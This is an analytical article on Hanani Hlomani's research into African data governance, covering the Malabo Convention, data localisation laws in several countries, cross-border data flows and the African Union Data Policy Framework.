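# Hanani Hlomani on African data governance and the African Union Data Policy Framework

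## Hanani Hlomani's work and the African data rules it addresses

Hanani Hlomani is a legal researcher who writes about data governance in African states, meaning the laws, institutions and standards that determine who may collect, use, share and move data. He is a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town that works on digital policy and inequality. In his main study, he and Caroline Ncube, a law scholar at the University of Cape Town, argue that data should cross African borders more freely under common rules. African governments have regulated data mostly through national laws, and those laws mostly cover personal information. One treaty and several African Union policies supplement them.

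Hlomani trained as a lawyer. Research ICT Africa's profile, *Hanani Hlomani*, lists a first law degree from the University of Fort Hare, followed by a master's in intellectual property law and doctoral study in commercial law at the University of Cape Town. He has worked as a research assistant and law reporter for organisations including the African Legal Information Institute, and has advised on commercial and entertainment law. His Tech Policy Press biography lists his research areas as data regulation and "information disorders". The second term covers false or misleading information that damages democratic life, regardless of who spreads it or why.

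### The texts

Hlomani's study with Ncube exists in three versions. The first is *Data Regulation in Africa* (Ncube and Hlomani 2022), a February 2022 policy brief for the African Economic Research Consortium. A working paper with the same title followed a year later (Hlomani and Ncube 2023). The third version is a chapter in the 2023 book *Data Governance and Policy in Africa*. All three deal with the free flow of data, open data and cybersecurity, and look to the European Union for lessons. Because they come from the same research, their agreement doesn't strengthen the argument.

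Hlomani has also taught the African Union Data Policy Framework (the Framework), a policy document from 2022. His undated slides, *African Data Policy Framework*, were made for the African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG), a short course for people from government, business and civil society. They were probably for the September 2023 session in Abuja. According to the course outline (AfriSIG, 2023), participants in that session split into five groups, from members of parliament to civil society and media, and negotiated guidelines for putting the Framework into practice. The slides mostly restate the Framework's objectives and principles, so they are poor evidence of Hlomani's own views on it.

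Most of his other writing is on information disorders and AI, nearly always with Scott Timcke, a political economist at the same think tank:

- Timcke, Orembo and Hlomani (2023), in *Information Disorders in Africa*, summarised English-language journal articles, with most attention to Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe (January 2023).
- Timcke, Hlomani and colleagues (2023), in *Dissent and Resistance to Silicon Valley AI Narratives*, wrote about the stories that technology companies tell about AI (March 2023).
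- Timcke, Orembo and colleagues (2023), in *The Materials of Misinformation on the African Continent*, reviewed elections, armed conflicts and platform practices. Hlomani is the third of four authors (April 2023). Their list of outputs also includes a policy brief by Timcke and Hlomani on data governance in Zimbabwe.
- Timcke and Hlomani's *Decoding the Ballot* is a 70-page report on AI and African democracy. Its suggested citation reads February 2023, but Research ICT Africa lists it under 5 February 2024, and the later date fits the essay below, which calls the report recent.
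- Timcke and Hlomani (2024), in *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, presented that report to a general audience (16 February 2024).

The two research areas overlap in election campaigns. Timcke and colleagues describe how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica took personal information from Facebook, which was then used in fear-based political advertising in Kenya's 2013 elections. They add that Kenyan parties could also look for voters' details in government registries, the customer database of the mobile-money service M-Pesa, and the paper registers that visitors sign when entering a building. Whether a party may lawfully use any of these sources is a question of data governance.

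### Basic terms

Hlomani and Ncube start by distinguishing personal from non-personal data, because they think the law should treat the two differently. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name or an identity number qualifies, and a phone number or a record of someone's location can too. Non-personal data identifies nobody. It includes data that never identified anyone, such as weather readings and share prices, and personal data that has been anonymised by removing everything that pointed to an individual.

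The word "identifiable" is hard to interpret. In the Breyer case of 2016, a German politician objected to federal websites storing their visitors' internet addresses. Such an address doesn't name anyone, but the visitor's internet provider can match it to a customer. The EU's Court of Justice held that the address can be personal data for the website operator even though another company holds the matching record. Hlomani and Ncube read this broadly, treating data as personal if it identifies a person once somebody obtains further information from a third party. The court's test was a little narrower, because it asked whether the operator had means of identification that it was reasonably likely to use. On either reading, the same file may be personal data for a firm that can match it and non-personal for one that can't. Hlomani and Ncube therefore warn that if a country's law takes no account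 of non-personal data, that data may end up under restrictions meant for personal data.

A cross-border data flow is a transfer of data from one country to another for storage or use. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, or a transfer rule strict enough to have that effect. Data sovereignty is a state's authority over data connected with its territory or people. It does not require domestic storage, because a state can bind a company by law and still let it keep its records on a foreign server.

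"Data specificity" is Hlomani and Ncube's own term for when a state specifies which kinds of data may move freely and which may not. A government might let traffic counts leave the country but not medical records. Open data standards are shared, reusable rules for publishing data so that others can read and combine it. Hlomani and Ncube give the example of the General Transit Feed Specification, a format Google developed that public transport agencies use to publish their timetables. Any trip-planning application that reads the format can use data from any agency that publishes in it.

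### Who makes the rules

National, regional and continental bodies all make data rules, and the national rules have the most direct force. Parliaments pass data protection acts, and regulators enforce them. Central banks and telecommunications regulators also make data rules for the firms they license, so a bank or mobile operator may answer to two authorities for the same records.

Countries can take years to apply a data protection law after passing it. South Africa enacted its Protection of Personal Information Act in 2013, but it came into full force only in July 2021. Angola passed its law in 2011 and created the enforcement agency in October 2019, and Hlomani and Ncube found no significant enforcement there when they wrote.

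Regional economic communities, the blocs through which neighbouring states coordinate trade and policy, come next. Some of their texts bind members, while others are model laws, which a parliament may copy, amend or ignore. The main regional texts that Hlomani and Ncube list from before the continental treaty are these:

| Bloc | Text | Year | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Africa (ECOWAS) | Supplementary Act | 2010 | Personal data |
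| West Africa (ECOWAS) | Directive | 2011 | Cybercrime |
| Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) | Model bill | 2011 | Cybercrime |
| Southern Africa (SADC) | Two model laws | 2012 | Personal data; cybercrime |

Model laws have a weak record in at least one region. The Economic Community of Central African States adopted one in 2016, and by 2018 only three of its ten members had a national privacy law. The Arab Maghreb Union, in North Africa, had not tried to regulate data collectively.

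The African Union has 55 member states. It can adopt a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or endorse a policy, which binds nobody until governments turn it into national law or policy. This process is called domestication, and Mozambique is now doing it with the African Union Data Policy Framework. The German development agency GIZ reports in *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa* that officials and other stakeholders met in Maputo to validate a draft national data governance policy aligned with the Framework.

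### The Malabo Convention

The treaty is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection. The Union adopted it in 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, hence the usual name. Its data protection part rests on six principles in Article 13, which apply to anyone who processes personal data:

1. Consent and legitimacy: processing needs the person's consent or another ground that the treaty recognises.
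2. Lawfulness and fairness: nobody may collect or process the data by fraud or other unlawful means.
3. Purpose, relevance and storage: the collector must have a specified purpose, take only what that purpose needs and keep it no longer than necessary.
4. Accuracy: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date.
5. Transparency: whoever controls the data must disclose information about the processing.
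6. Confidentiality and security: the controller must protect the data, especially when sending it over a network.

Article 14 adds stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information on health, race, religion, political opinion or criminal proceedings. People whose data an organisation holds have a right to be told about the processing, to see the data, to object, and to have the data corrected or erased. The organisation must keep the data confidential and secure, and limit its storage of the data. It also has a less familiar duty of "sustainability", which requires it to keep the data usable as equipment changes.

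The treaty's cybersecurity part requires each state to adopt a national policy and strategy, pass criminal laws against attacks on computer systems, and set up institutions that can respond to incidents and help with prosecutions. States must also protect critical information infrastructure, the systems that essential services and national security depend on, and cooperate with each other across borders. The treaty does not define cybersecurity, however, an omission that Hlomani and Ncube regret.

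Their larger complaint is about non-personal data. They argue that the treaty's privacy rules concern people and its security rules concentrate on national infrastructure, so a commercial dataset about soil or freight traffic falls largely outside both. This is mostly right. Data that identifies nobody raises no privacy question in the ordinary sense, but Article 25 gives it some protection by obliging states to punish attacks on computer systems and any data they process. The treaty leaves open everything short of an attack, including who may have access to such data, on what terms they may share it, and whether it may leave the country.

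Mauritania supplied the last of the fifteen required ratifications in May 2023, and the treaty took effect after a thirty-day wait, on 8 June 2023, nine years after its adoption. Hlomani and Ncube date its entry into force to May, when Mauritania ratified. A year later the treaty still had 15 ratifications, which left some 40 members of the Union unbound. The Framework recommends that the remaining states ratify as soon as possible.

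### How many countries have a law

Hlomani and Ncube found that about 24 of Africa's 55 countries had some form of regulation aimed mainly at protecting personal data, and they counted about four draft laws. By 2024, an estimated 36 of 54 countries had comprehensive data protection laws. (The totals differ because the African Union counts the Sahrawi Republic, which is not a member of the United Nations.) The later count included only comprehensive laws, a stricter standard than "some form" of regulation, so looser counting can't explain the rise. Parliaments seldom repeal such laws, so the 2026 figure is probably at least 36.

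Hlomani and Ncube largely attribute the spread of these laws to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which restricts the transfer of Europeans' personal data to countries with weaker protection. The GDPR surely influenced later legislators, but it can't account for the West African act of 2010, Angola's law of 2011, South Africa's act of 2013 or the Malabo Convention, which all came before it. European influence is older than the GDPR, though, and Hlomani and Ncube note that Angola's drafters borrowed from EU and Portuguese law.

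### When the chapter was written

The book chapter came out in 2023, but parts of it are older. In one passage, Hlomani and Ncube give the time of writing as October 2021 and report that the African Union Commission has "formulated" the Framework. The Union's Executive Council endorsed it only in February 2022, according to the African Union's *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022), and King'ori, Quee and Dorwart, in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*, say it was released on 28 July 2022. Yet the paragraph that gives the October 2021 date also says that the Malabo Convention entered into force in May 2023, so Hlomani and Ncube evidently updated some sentences and not others. On Kenya, one sentence says the regulations under the country's data protection act are still in development, and the next paragraph describes three published drafts.

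The chapter is therefore not a commentary on the final Framework, and agreement between the two doesn't show what Hlomani thinks of the finished document. Hlomani and Ncube call the Malabo Convention the only continental legal instrument on personal data and cybersecurity. The Framework didn't change that, because it is not legally binding, as the Ugandan digital-policy organisation CIPESA notes in *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework Brief*. But the chapter's remark that African states had done very little else together on data protection is out of date. The Framework now sets out a common policy, and the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), which the chapter describes as still under negotiation, covers data transfers.

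## Free movement of data and laws that keep data inside a country

Hlomani and Ncube want African states to open their borders to data and hold back only the kinds they have named. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Data gains value when people move it and combine it with other data.
2. Personal and non-personal data need different rules.
3. Localisation raises costs, above all for small firms.
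4. Security depends on controls such as encryption, and a server's location has little to do with it.
5. So states should open cross-border flows and restrict only specified kinds of data.

The first premise starts from the fact that using data doesn't use it up. A hospital that has treated six patients with a rare disease learns little from its own files, but ten such hospitals could learn a good deal by sharing their sixty. Hlomani and Ncube go further and write that data is "not valuable when it is stagnant". That can't be quite right, since a land registry is useful even if no record ever leaves the ministry, but their argument only needs the weaker claim that moving data often adds value.

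Localisation raises costs because a firm that works in several countries has to rent servers in each. Most of that cost is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If local hosting cost a hypothetical $20,000 a year per country, a firm in five countries would pay $100,000. That is 10% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $1 million and 0.01% for an operator with $1 billion.

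They argue that large cloud companies can afford better security than most African organisations. Two Kenyan lawyers, Wanjiku and Khaoma (2024), agree in *A case for continental cooperation* that location doesn't determine security, and add that monitoring tools detect attacks better when they can compare traffic from many countries. In 2020 the credit bureau Experian sold personal data on about 24 million South Africans to a fraudster posing as a client, according to Chen, Daza Jaller and Begazo (2023) in *Regulating Data Protection and Cybersecurity in Africa*. Neither moving the server nor encrypting the data would have helped, because Experian handed the data over itself. "Controls" therefore has to include checking who the customer is.

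The conclusion depends most on this fourth premise. Hlomani and Ncube believe that most African localisation laws exist because governments think data is safer when it is kept inside the country, and they call that belief a fallacy. If they are right about the motive, refuting the belief removes the reason for those laws. But governments with other reasons can accept the security argument and still keep their laws.

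### The European model

The EU, which Hlomani and Ncube use as their benchmark, has one regulation for personal data and another for non-personal data. The GDPR sets a common standard for personal data and, in return, forbids member states to block its movement within the EU on privacy grounds. The 2018 regulation on non-personal data bans national localisation rules unless public security justifies them, and lets public authorities obtain data they are entitled to see even when it is stored in another member state. If the personal and non-personal data in a dataset cannot be separated, the GDPR applies to all of it.

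The GDPR lets personal data move freely within the EU but restricts its export, so the European model supports free movement among African states with common rules much better than free movement between Africa and the rest of the world. Hlomani and Ncube argue for both kinds of movement. Their survey includes a small African version of the European arrangement. Under Côte d'Ivoire's 2013 law, a firm needs the regulator's approval to process personal data outside the West African bloc ECOWAS, but not inside it.

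Which regulation applies depends on whether the data is personal, and since Breyer that has depended on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the question in September 2025. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. The EU agency for failing banks collected comments from former shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key to the codes. The court held that the comments remained personal data for the agency but may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, treats this as explicit confirmation of the "relative" approach.

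This complicates the second premise. If a Kenyan hospital sends coded patient records to a laboratory in Ghana, the records are personal data for the hospital but may not be for the laboratory. A law that exempts non-personal data from transfer rules leaves open whether the hospital's or the laboratory's view counts.

Europe is also revising the model. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a bill to simplify the EU's digital laws, would repeal the 2018 regulation but move its ban on localisation into the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data. The bill also proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that they rejected the narrower definition. The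 European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the bill was still a proposal in mid-November.

The rule that matters most to Hlomani and Ncube would therefore survive. One of their lessons from Europe is less convincing now. They praised the EU for spreading data law over several instruments, because legislators could then amend one without disturbing the others. The European Commission now complains of overlaps and mismatched definitions, and wants to merge four of those instruments into one. African drafters should therefore copy the ban without dividing their data law in the same way.

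### Shared formats

Hlomani and Ncube add open data standards to their argument because a right to move data is of little use if the recipient can't read it. Their main example, the General Transit Feed Specification, works because every transport agency fills in the same plain tables of stops, routes, trips and arrival times.

Timetables are an easy case because they contain no personal data and governments rarely object to their publication, so the gain comes from the format and not from letting data cross borders. For a lot of non-personal data, localisation may not be the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues examined the rules of 27 African countries as of June 2020. Fewer than a fifth required public bodies to use common technical standards, and about half had no open data law or policy for the whole public sector. They also cite an index in which only 28 of 420 African government datasets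 carried an open licence. Governments in that position would probably gain more from publishing their data properly than from repealing a localisation law.

### Rwanda's fine on MTN

In May 2017 Rwanda's telecommunications regulator fined the mobile operator MTN US$8.5 million for keeping Rwandan customers' data in Uganda and running its IT services from outside the country. The legal basis for the fine was MTN's operating licence. A 2012 order kept critical government data in the national data centre, but Rwanda published its general data protection law only in October 2021. A foreign firm searching Rwanda's legislation in 2017 for rules on customer data could easily have missed the licence condition.

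MTN had centralised its operations and avoided paying for the same equipment twice, as Hlomani and Ncube recommend that multinationals do. They suggest that such a large fine may deter other firms from using remote storage, but they don't name any firm that was deterred.

The case supports them in one respect, because the regulator could fine MTN even though the data was in Uganda. But a fine does not give Rwandan inspectors access to a Ugandan building, and Ugandan police could enter it with a warrant. Mobile operators' records show who called whom, and from roughly where. In 2019 relations between the two countries became so bad that Rwanda closed its main border crossing with Uganda for almost three years. Encryption standards would not have reassured an official who had worried about Ugandan hosting in 2017.

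Rwanda has since moved further from Hlomani and Ncube's position. Its 2021 law requires firms to store personal data in Rwanda unless the supervisory authority authorises them to store it abroad.

### Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa

The four countries differ less in how strict they are than in which data they want to keep:

| Country | Data | Must it stay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | Data for listed state interests, such as elections and health care | Yes, or at least a copy (2021 regulations) |
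| Kenya | Other personal data | No, if the sender can show adequate safeguards or another legal ground |
| Nigeria | Telecom subscribers' data | Yes (2015 guidelines) |
| Nigeria | Domestic card payments | Processors must route them locally (2011 guidelines) |
| Senegal | Government data | Yes (2021 presidential announcement) |
| South Africa | Government data bearing on national security | Yes (2024 policy) |
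| South Africa | Other personal data | No, if the recipient gives similar protection or another ground applies |

Two of these rules were drafts when Hlomani and Ncube described them, and both became milder. In Kenya, the draft they describe required firms processing data for a "public good" both to use a server in the country and to keep a copy there. The final regulations, in force since February 2022, let firms do either. South Africa's 2021 draft policy on data and cloud computing would have required all data connected with critical infrastructure to be processed locally, and it declared all data generated in South Africa to be the country's property. The final policy of May 2024 dropped the property claim but still required data that bears on national security to be stored in the country.

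Nigeria passed its first comprehensive data protection act in 2023, after the paper was written. The act lets organizations send personal data abroad to places with adequate protection, or on grounds such as consent. The hosting and card-payment rules are separate, so a Nigerian bank may be allowed to send a customer's file abroad but still have to route that customer's card payments within Nigeria.

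A law that allows data transfers can still keep data inside a country in practice. Wanjiku and Khaoma point out that each country decides for itself what "adequate" protection means. A sender who can't tell whether a recipient qualifies will often not send the data. Standard contracts can fill the gap, but if every country requires its own clauses, a firm in ten countries needs ten contracts. This is a strong argument for common rules, and it doesn't depend on Hlomani and Ncube's claims about security.

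### What location decides

A server's location helps determine which police force can seize it and which court can order its owner to open it. Global Relay's *Crossborder data flows in Africa*, an article by the legal expert Bridget Mafusire and the digital-rights specialist Kuda Hove, puts foreign surveillance first among the motives for data sovereignty. Encryption offers partial protection. If a ministry encrypts its backups and keeps the only key, a foreign government that seizes the disks cannot read them. But a cloud company that has to search the data or calculate with it usually needs it in readable form, at least briefly, and a court can then order the company to hand it over.

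Storing data inside a country also gives it only partial protection. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must produce data they control, wherever they store it, so an American warrant can cover a Kenyan clinic's data on an American company's server in Nairobi. Hlomani and Ncube write that neither a server's location nor its owner's nationality has much to do with security. This is largely true of security against hackers but false of security against governments, for which the owner's nationality may matter more than the server's location. Senegal's government data centre, which President Macky Sall presented as a step towards digital sovereignty, was built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment.

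Hlomani and Ncube's best reply is their proposal for mutual assistance agreements, in which states agree to give each other's data similar protection and to investigate cross-border crimes. If Rwanda could have obtained MTN's records from Uganda within days, it would have had less reason to insist on a Rwandan server. Europe's 2018 regulation has a guarantee of this kind. Such an agreement would do little to stop a host government that wants to spy. But localisation also carries a risk of spying, because the government most interested in a citizen's messages is often the citizen's own, and localisation puts the server within its reach.

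Other localisation rules have an industrial purpose. Nigeria's hosting rule is part of guidelines for developing local content in the technology sector. Egypt's communications minister linked the country's 2020 data protection law to efforts to build a domestic data-centre industry. Hlomani and Ncube report both, but their security argument doesn't address either policy. Global Relay also describes the "data colonialism" complaint that foreign platforms take most of the value from African data and leave Africa "data-rich but value-poor".

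Cost is a better objection to these policies than security. Data centres need a great deal of capital and steady, affordable electricity, which many African countries lack. Mafusire and Hove warn that strict localisation can raise business costs and keep firms out of the market, which would shrink the digital economy it was meant to build. In effect, every company that uses data pays to support the few that store it. A government could subsidise data centres openly instead, but voters could then see the price, which may be why localisation is more tempting.

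### Anonymised data

Hlomani and Ncube count anonymised personal data as non-personal and see value in opening it up, but removing names often doesn't make people anonymous. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. Knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone with that knowledge could probably find the rest of the person's movements in the data. Open data makes this somewhat easier, because each new public dataset gives an attacker more information to match against the records.

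A regulator can respond to this objection by allowing the export of totals instead of individual records, and by requiring recipients to promise not to re-identify anyone. Both measures help, but totals are less useful to researchers and the promise is hard to enforce abroad. The objection doesn't apply to data that was never about people, such as soil readings or freight volumes, so the second premise is sound for that data. The premise is doubtful for much of the data that companies most want.

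### Who measured the gains

Hlomani and Ncube conclude that open policies "have generated better security measures and better revenues" for the countries that adopted them. They never compare these countries with others, so the study gives no reason to believe this. Their evidence for smaller claims is also thin. In the working paper, the passage on benefits to individuals, countries and organisations has twelve endnotes. Nine cite a single report by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, whose members include MTN. Two more cite a staffing-industry research firm for the US$82 billion that the world spent on online freelance work in 2018. This global figure doesn't show how much of the spending depended on open data rules.

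Their most striking figure is for Europe, where they say live traffic navigation could save up to 730 million hours and €20 billion in labour costs. Their source is a post on the blogging site Medium. Even if the figure is right, the saving comes from drivers having traffic data, whether or not the data crosses a border. Traffic data is also an odd example of non-personal data, since traffic maps draw heavily on the locations of people's phones.

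Mobile operators have a stake in the debate over localisation, but they can still be right about its costs, because they pay for the duplicate servers. They have less reason to count what a regulator loses when records go abroad, or what a customer loses in a leak. Hlomani and Ncube also cite a report on South Africa by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its funders. The report estimates that each one-point rise on an index of data restrictions cuts a country's trade by 7% over five years. Hlomani and Ncube don't use that estimate, which would at least have indicated the size of the harm. The arithmetic alone makes it believable that localisation costs small firms more, but nobody in the study has measured how much African economies would gain by dropping it.

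### Which kinds of data a state may name

Hlomani and Ncube use data specificity to reconcile open data flows with a state's authority over its data. This meets several of the objections above, because a government worried about foreign surveillance can keep defence files in the country and let rainfall data leave. Kenya and South Africa now take a similar approach. Kenya's did not come from the study, because its draft regulations already singled out certain data when Hlomani and Ncube described them.

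They don't supply a test for what belongs on the list. In its 2021 draft, South Africa claimed all data generated in the country, and a state could list nearly everything and still satisfy their definition. Under the European rule, non-personal data moves by default unless a state can justify stopping it. To pass the test for doing so, the state must face a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to public security, and the restriction may go no further than necessary. African parliaments could write this default and this test into national law now. Europe also has a court that can overrule a government that applies the exception too broadly. African states would have to give some outside body that power over rules that many of them regard as a matter of sovereignty.

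## Data sovereignty and the African Union Data Policy Framework

When the African Union drew up its Data Policy Framework, no continental rule limited data localisation, so no African court could enforce such a limit as the EU's court does. The Framework did not create such a rule. In it, African governments endorsed two aims: data should cross borders as freely as possible, and each state should keep its sovereignty. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what sovereignty means, and the Framework gives the term more than one meaning.

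### Who wrote it

In February 2020 the Union's Executive Council told the African Union Commission to prepare a continental data policy. The Commission hired the think tank Research ICT Africa in 2021 to help a task team draft it, and the German agency GIZ made that support possible, according to Research ICT Africa's project page, *African Union Data Policy Framework*. For the public consultation, Research ICT Africa held a meeting on 29 July 2021 and accepted submissions until 2 August, according to Vellum's *Data Policy Framework for Africa*, a notice on a Kenyan website. Experts from member states then commented at an online workshop. The framework was endorsed in February 2022 and published that July.

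Endorsement creates no legal duty. The principles have the grammar of a treaty (states "shall" cooperate), but no parliament ratified them.

No source confirms that Hlomani helped to write the Framework. In the acknowledgements, the African Union thanks two dozen outside contributors by name, including staff of the World Bank and the mobile-industry body GSMA, but not Hlomani. It credits Research ICT Africa only as an institution, so the absence of his name is little evidence either way.

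### Seven principles

Hlomani's slides shorten the official principles for teaching, and in two places the shorter version changes the meaning:

| Principle | Hlomani's slides | Official text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation | States exchange data and make their systems work together | The same |
| Integration | Remove "undue" legal barriers to data flows within Africa, subject to necessary measures such as data protection | Remove legal barriers, subject only to necessary security, human rights and data protection |
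| Fairness and inclusiveness | Offer benefits to all Africans and redress inequalities | Also respond to people whom technology has marginalised |
| Trust, safety and accountability | Build secure systems that answer to the people in the data | The same |
| Sovereignty | States wish to keep oversight of their data and should build the capacity to manage it | Build the capacity to manage data, take advantage of data flows and govern data appropriately |
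| Comprehensive and forward-looking | Encourage investment through infrastructure, skills and harmonised laws | The same |
| Integrity and justice | Use data lawfully, without discrimination and with respect for human rights | Much the same |

The word "undue" lets a government keep any barrier it considers justified, whereas the official text allows only necessary ones. The official sovereignty principle also includes taking advantage of data flows, so a state that learns to use foreign data well exercises its sovereignty. The slides omit this and start with the wish for oversight. Someone who saw only the slides would think the Framework accommodates restrictive governments more than it does. The slides err in the other direction in one objective, where data flows "freely" instead of "as freely as possible", as in the official text. These differences probably come from shortening the text,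 not from a position of Hlomani's.

The Framework isn't consistent about its principles either. Its executive summary gives a different list, which includes accessibility and interoperability but not sovereignty. Participants at the Abuja school, where Hlomani probably used the slides, had to choose among the seven. Their draft, AfriSIG's *Guidelines to inclusive, multistakeholder implementation of the African Union Data Policy Framework* (2023), copies the official wording and gives all seven equal weight, but then concentrates on trust and integration, on the grounds that the others arguably depend on them.

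### Sovereignty without local storage

The African Union Data Policy Framework first defines data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in its territory or passing through its networks. This definition is so broad that, taken literally, it would give Kenya a claim on a Ugandan email that travelled through the undersea cables at Mombasa. The framework then describes two forms of sovereignty without choosing between them. "Weak" sovereignty is led by the private sector and emphasizes people's digital rights, while "strong" sovereignty is led by the state and puts national security first.

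On this account, localisation is only one means of control, and a government should weigh its benefits and drawbacks before adopting it. The framework raises the familiar problems of cost and scarce data centres, and adds that keeping all data in the country, rather than just a copy, exposes it to cyberattacks and foreign surveillance. It is right about attacks, since a country with no backup abroad can lose all its data at once. The claim about surveillance is odd, because keeping every copy at home doesn't obviously make the data easier for a foreign government to read.

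The Framework recommends other means of control. States can agree to protect each other's data and provide a remedy when someone breaks the rules. They can give their data protection authority an explicit mandate over sovereignty. They can also explore data trusts, in which a trustee manages data under a legal duty to act for the beneficiaries, regardless of where the data is stored. For example, a farmers' cooperative could appoint a trustee to decide which seed companies may use its members' harvest records.

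This is close to Hlomani and Ncube's position. Like them, the African Union holds that security doesn't depend on where a server is, and that some states mistake protectionism for sovereignty. Their agreement adds little support, because Hlomani works for the institute that helped draft the framework.

The part on cross-border flows undoes some of this. There the African Union describes data sovereignty as the principle that data falls under the law of the country where it resides. Under that definition, a government that wants its own law to apply has a strong reason to keep the data at home. The Framework notes that modern data movements challenge the principle but doesn't withdraw it. It also affirms each state's right to stop outsiders from unfairly exploiting its markets, which a minister could cite in defence of a hosting rule like Nigeria's. Governments that want to localise data can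 therefore quote the Framework, as can companies that object.

The drafters are more cautious than Hlomani and Ncube about the gains from moving data freely. They acknowledge that critics dispute how much data flows help development, and that a significant share of the traffic moves within firms. MTN, for example, kept Rwandan customer records in Uganda. Doing so saved the company money, but that doesn't show that anyone else in either country benefited.

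### Sorting the data

Hlomani and Ncube share the idea of data specificity with the African Union, which uses the same phrase in its Data Policy Framework. The African Union wants any localisation rule to specify the data it covers, and wants transfer rules to be specific too, so that they don't accidentally block useful sharing. Hlomani and Ncube knew of the framework by October 2021 and could have taken the phrase from a draft, but it could equally have been in use at Research ICT Africa before either text.

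The Framework partly addresses how to decide what belongs on the list, which they left open. Under it, a government should assess the risks, consider possible harm to human rights and consult widely, including with civil society. But a ministry could complete all of these procedures and still list nearly everything, which Europe's default of free movement for non-personal data would not allow.

The African Union also wants shared categories of data. National regulators would issue guidelines on classifying data as one of their first tasks, and the Union would develop a common scheme for the continent. If Kenya treated a mobile-money record as financial data and Uganda treated it as telecommunications data, a firm working in both countries might face two sets of transfer rules for the same record, however specific each government had been. Panellists at a UN forum in December 2024 also favoured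 using categories to decide which data stays local, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* (2024).

Sorting data into personal and non-personal won't settle every case. Genetic sequences from plants and animals don't identify anyone, so under Hlomani and Ncube's scheme they would be candidates for free movement. But the African Union wants other countries to treat them as biological resources under the Convention on Biological Diversity, so that the people who look after a species share in the benefits of research on it. A state could put such sequences on its list, but the reason would be benefit-sharing, not privacy or security.

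### Tasks for states, regions and the Union

Most of the tasks fall to national governments. They should set up independent, funded data protection authorities, publish public data to open standards and set minimum standards for transferring data abroad. The African Union also wants reciprocity to be a central condition for cross-border flows. Reciprocity protects a country from opening up to neighbours that stay closed, but it also gives every government an excuse to wait for others to open first.

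Regional economic communities would play a supporting role by training officials, helping countries adopt the framework domestically, and building agreement on common rules. The Union assigned itself the work that would matter most for cross-border data: creating a transfer mechanism like those of the OECD and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, setting common criteria for "adequate" protection, and establishing a body to oversee transfers of personal data together with national regulators.

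The African Union recommends giving existing courts explicit power to hear data disputes. It suggests courts such as the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, those of the East African and West African blocs, and the Southern African tribunal, "once recapacitated". Southern African governments suspended that tribunal in 2010, after it ruled against Zimbabwe over the seizure of farms. The same governments may hesitate to let another court rule on their data.

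### Critics and supporters

In *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*, a legal analysis from Addis Ababa University, Yilma finds that the Framework offers little to advance data protection at continental, regional or national level. More progressive international models already exist, and Yilma expects states to ignore the Framework as they ignored the Malabo Convention.

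The first half of this criticism is largely right. The Framework has nine principles for processing personal data, and seven of them match the privacy guidelines that the OECD issued in 1980. The other two are data specificity and "consent and legitimacy", which is already in the Malabo Convention. A legislator who wanted a modern privacy law would learn more from Kenya's or South Africa's. But Yilma considers only privacy, and much of the Framework covers other subjects, such as open data, competition, taxation and non-personal data.

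The Framework's supporters are more hesitant than they first appear. In a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, King'ori, Quee and Dorwart credit the Framework with "unique and nuanced views", including the separation of sovereignty from localisation. But they make clear that their article only describes the Framework and doesn't identify its problems, so it can't count as a verdict on the Framework's usefulness.

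CIPESA's *Five Takeaways From the 2022 African Union Data Policy Framework* (2022) endorses the Framework, calls it an authoritative reference, and welcomes the "wiggle room" it leaves governments to protect national interests. CIPESA also predicts that countries that draw on the Framework will earn goodwill from others when they want to share data, but it names no country that has earned it.

CIPESA is nearly as pessimistic about the obstacles as Yilma. Uganda's information technology authority has had little success persuading ministries to move their data into one shared system, and CIPESA expects sharing between countries to be harder still. Governments are short of money, which they also need for food, health and education. Some governments shut down the internet during elections or use cybercrime laws against critics, and they are unlikely to welcome independent data regulators. The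 African Charter on Statistics, an earlier attempt at common data rules, is also a discouraging precedent because it took six years from adoption to entry into force.

### Mozambique's draft

Yilma's prediction can now be compared with events. GIZ names seven countries, about one in eight of the Union's members, that have worked with its programme to align their data governance with the Framework: Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, The Gambia, Lesotho, Mozambique, Sierra Leone and South Africa. These countries have not necessarily adopted the Framework, because a country can work on alignment for years without changing a law.

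Mozambique has made some progress towards its first national data governance policy and strategy. Beginning in July 2025, officials and other participants received training and discussed the content of both documents. The process ended in December with a workshop to validate the draft. The government still has to adopt the policy, fund it and pass any laws it requires.

Mozambique had ratified the Malabo Convention years earlier but still had no general data protection law when this work began. The binding treaty had therefore produced less there than a non-binding policy backed by a donor's staff and money. This is only one country, but its experience suggests that follow-up support may matter more than legal force, at least in the early stages.

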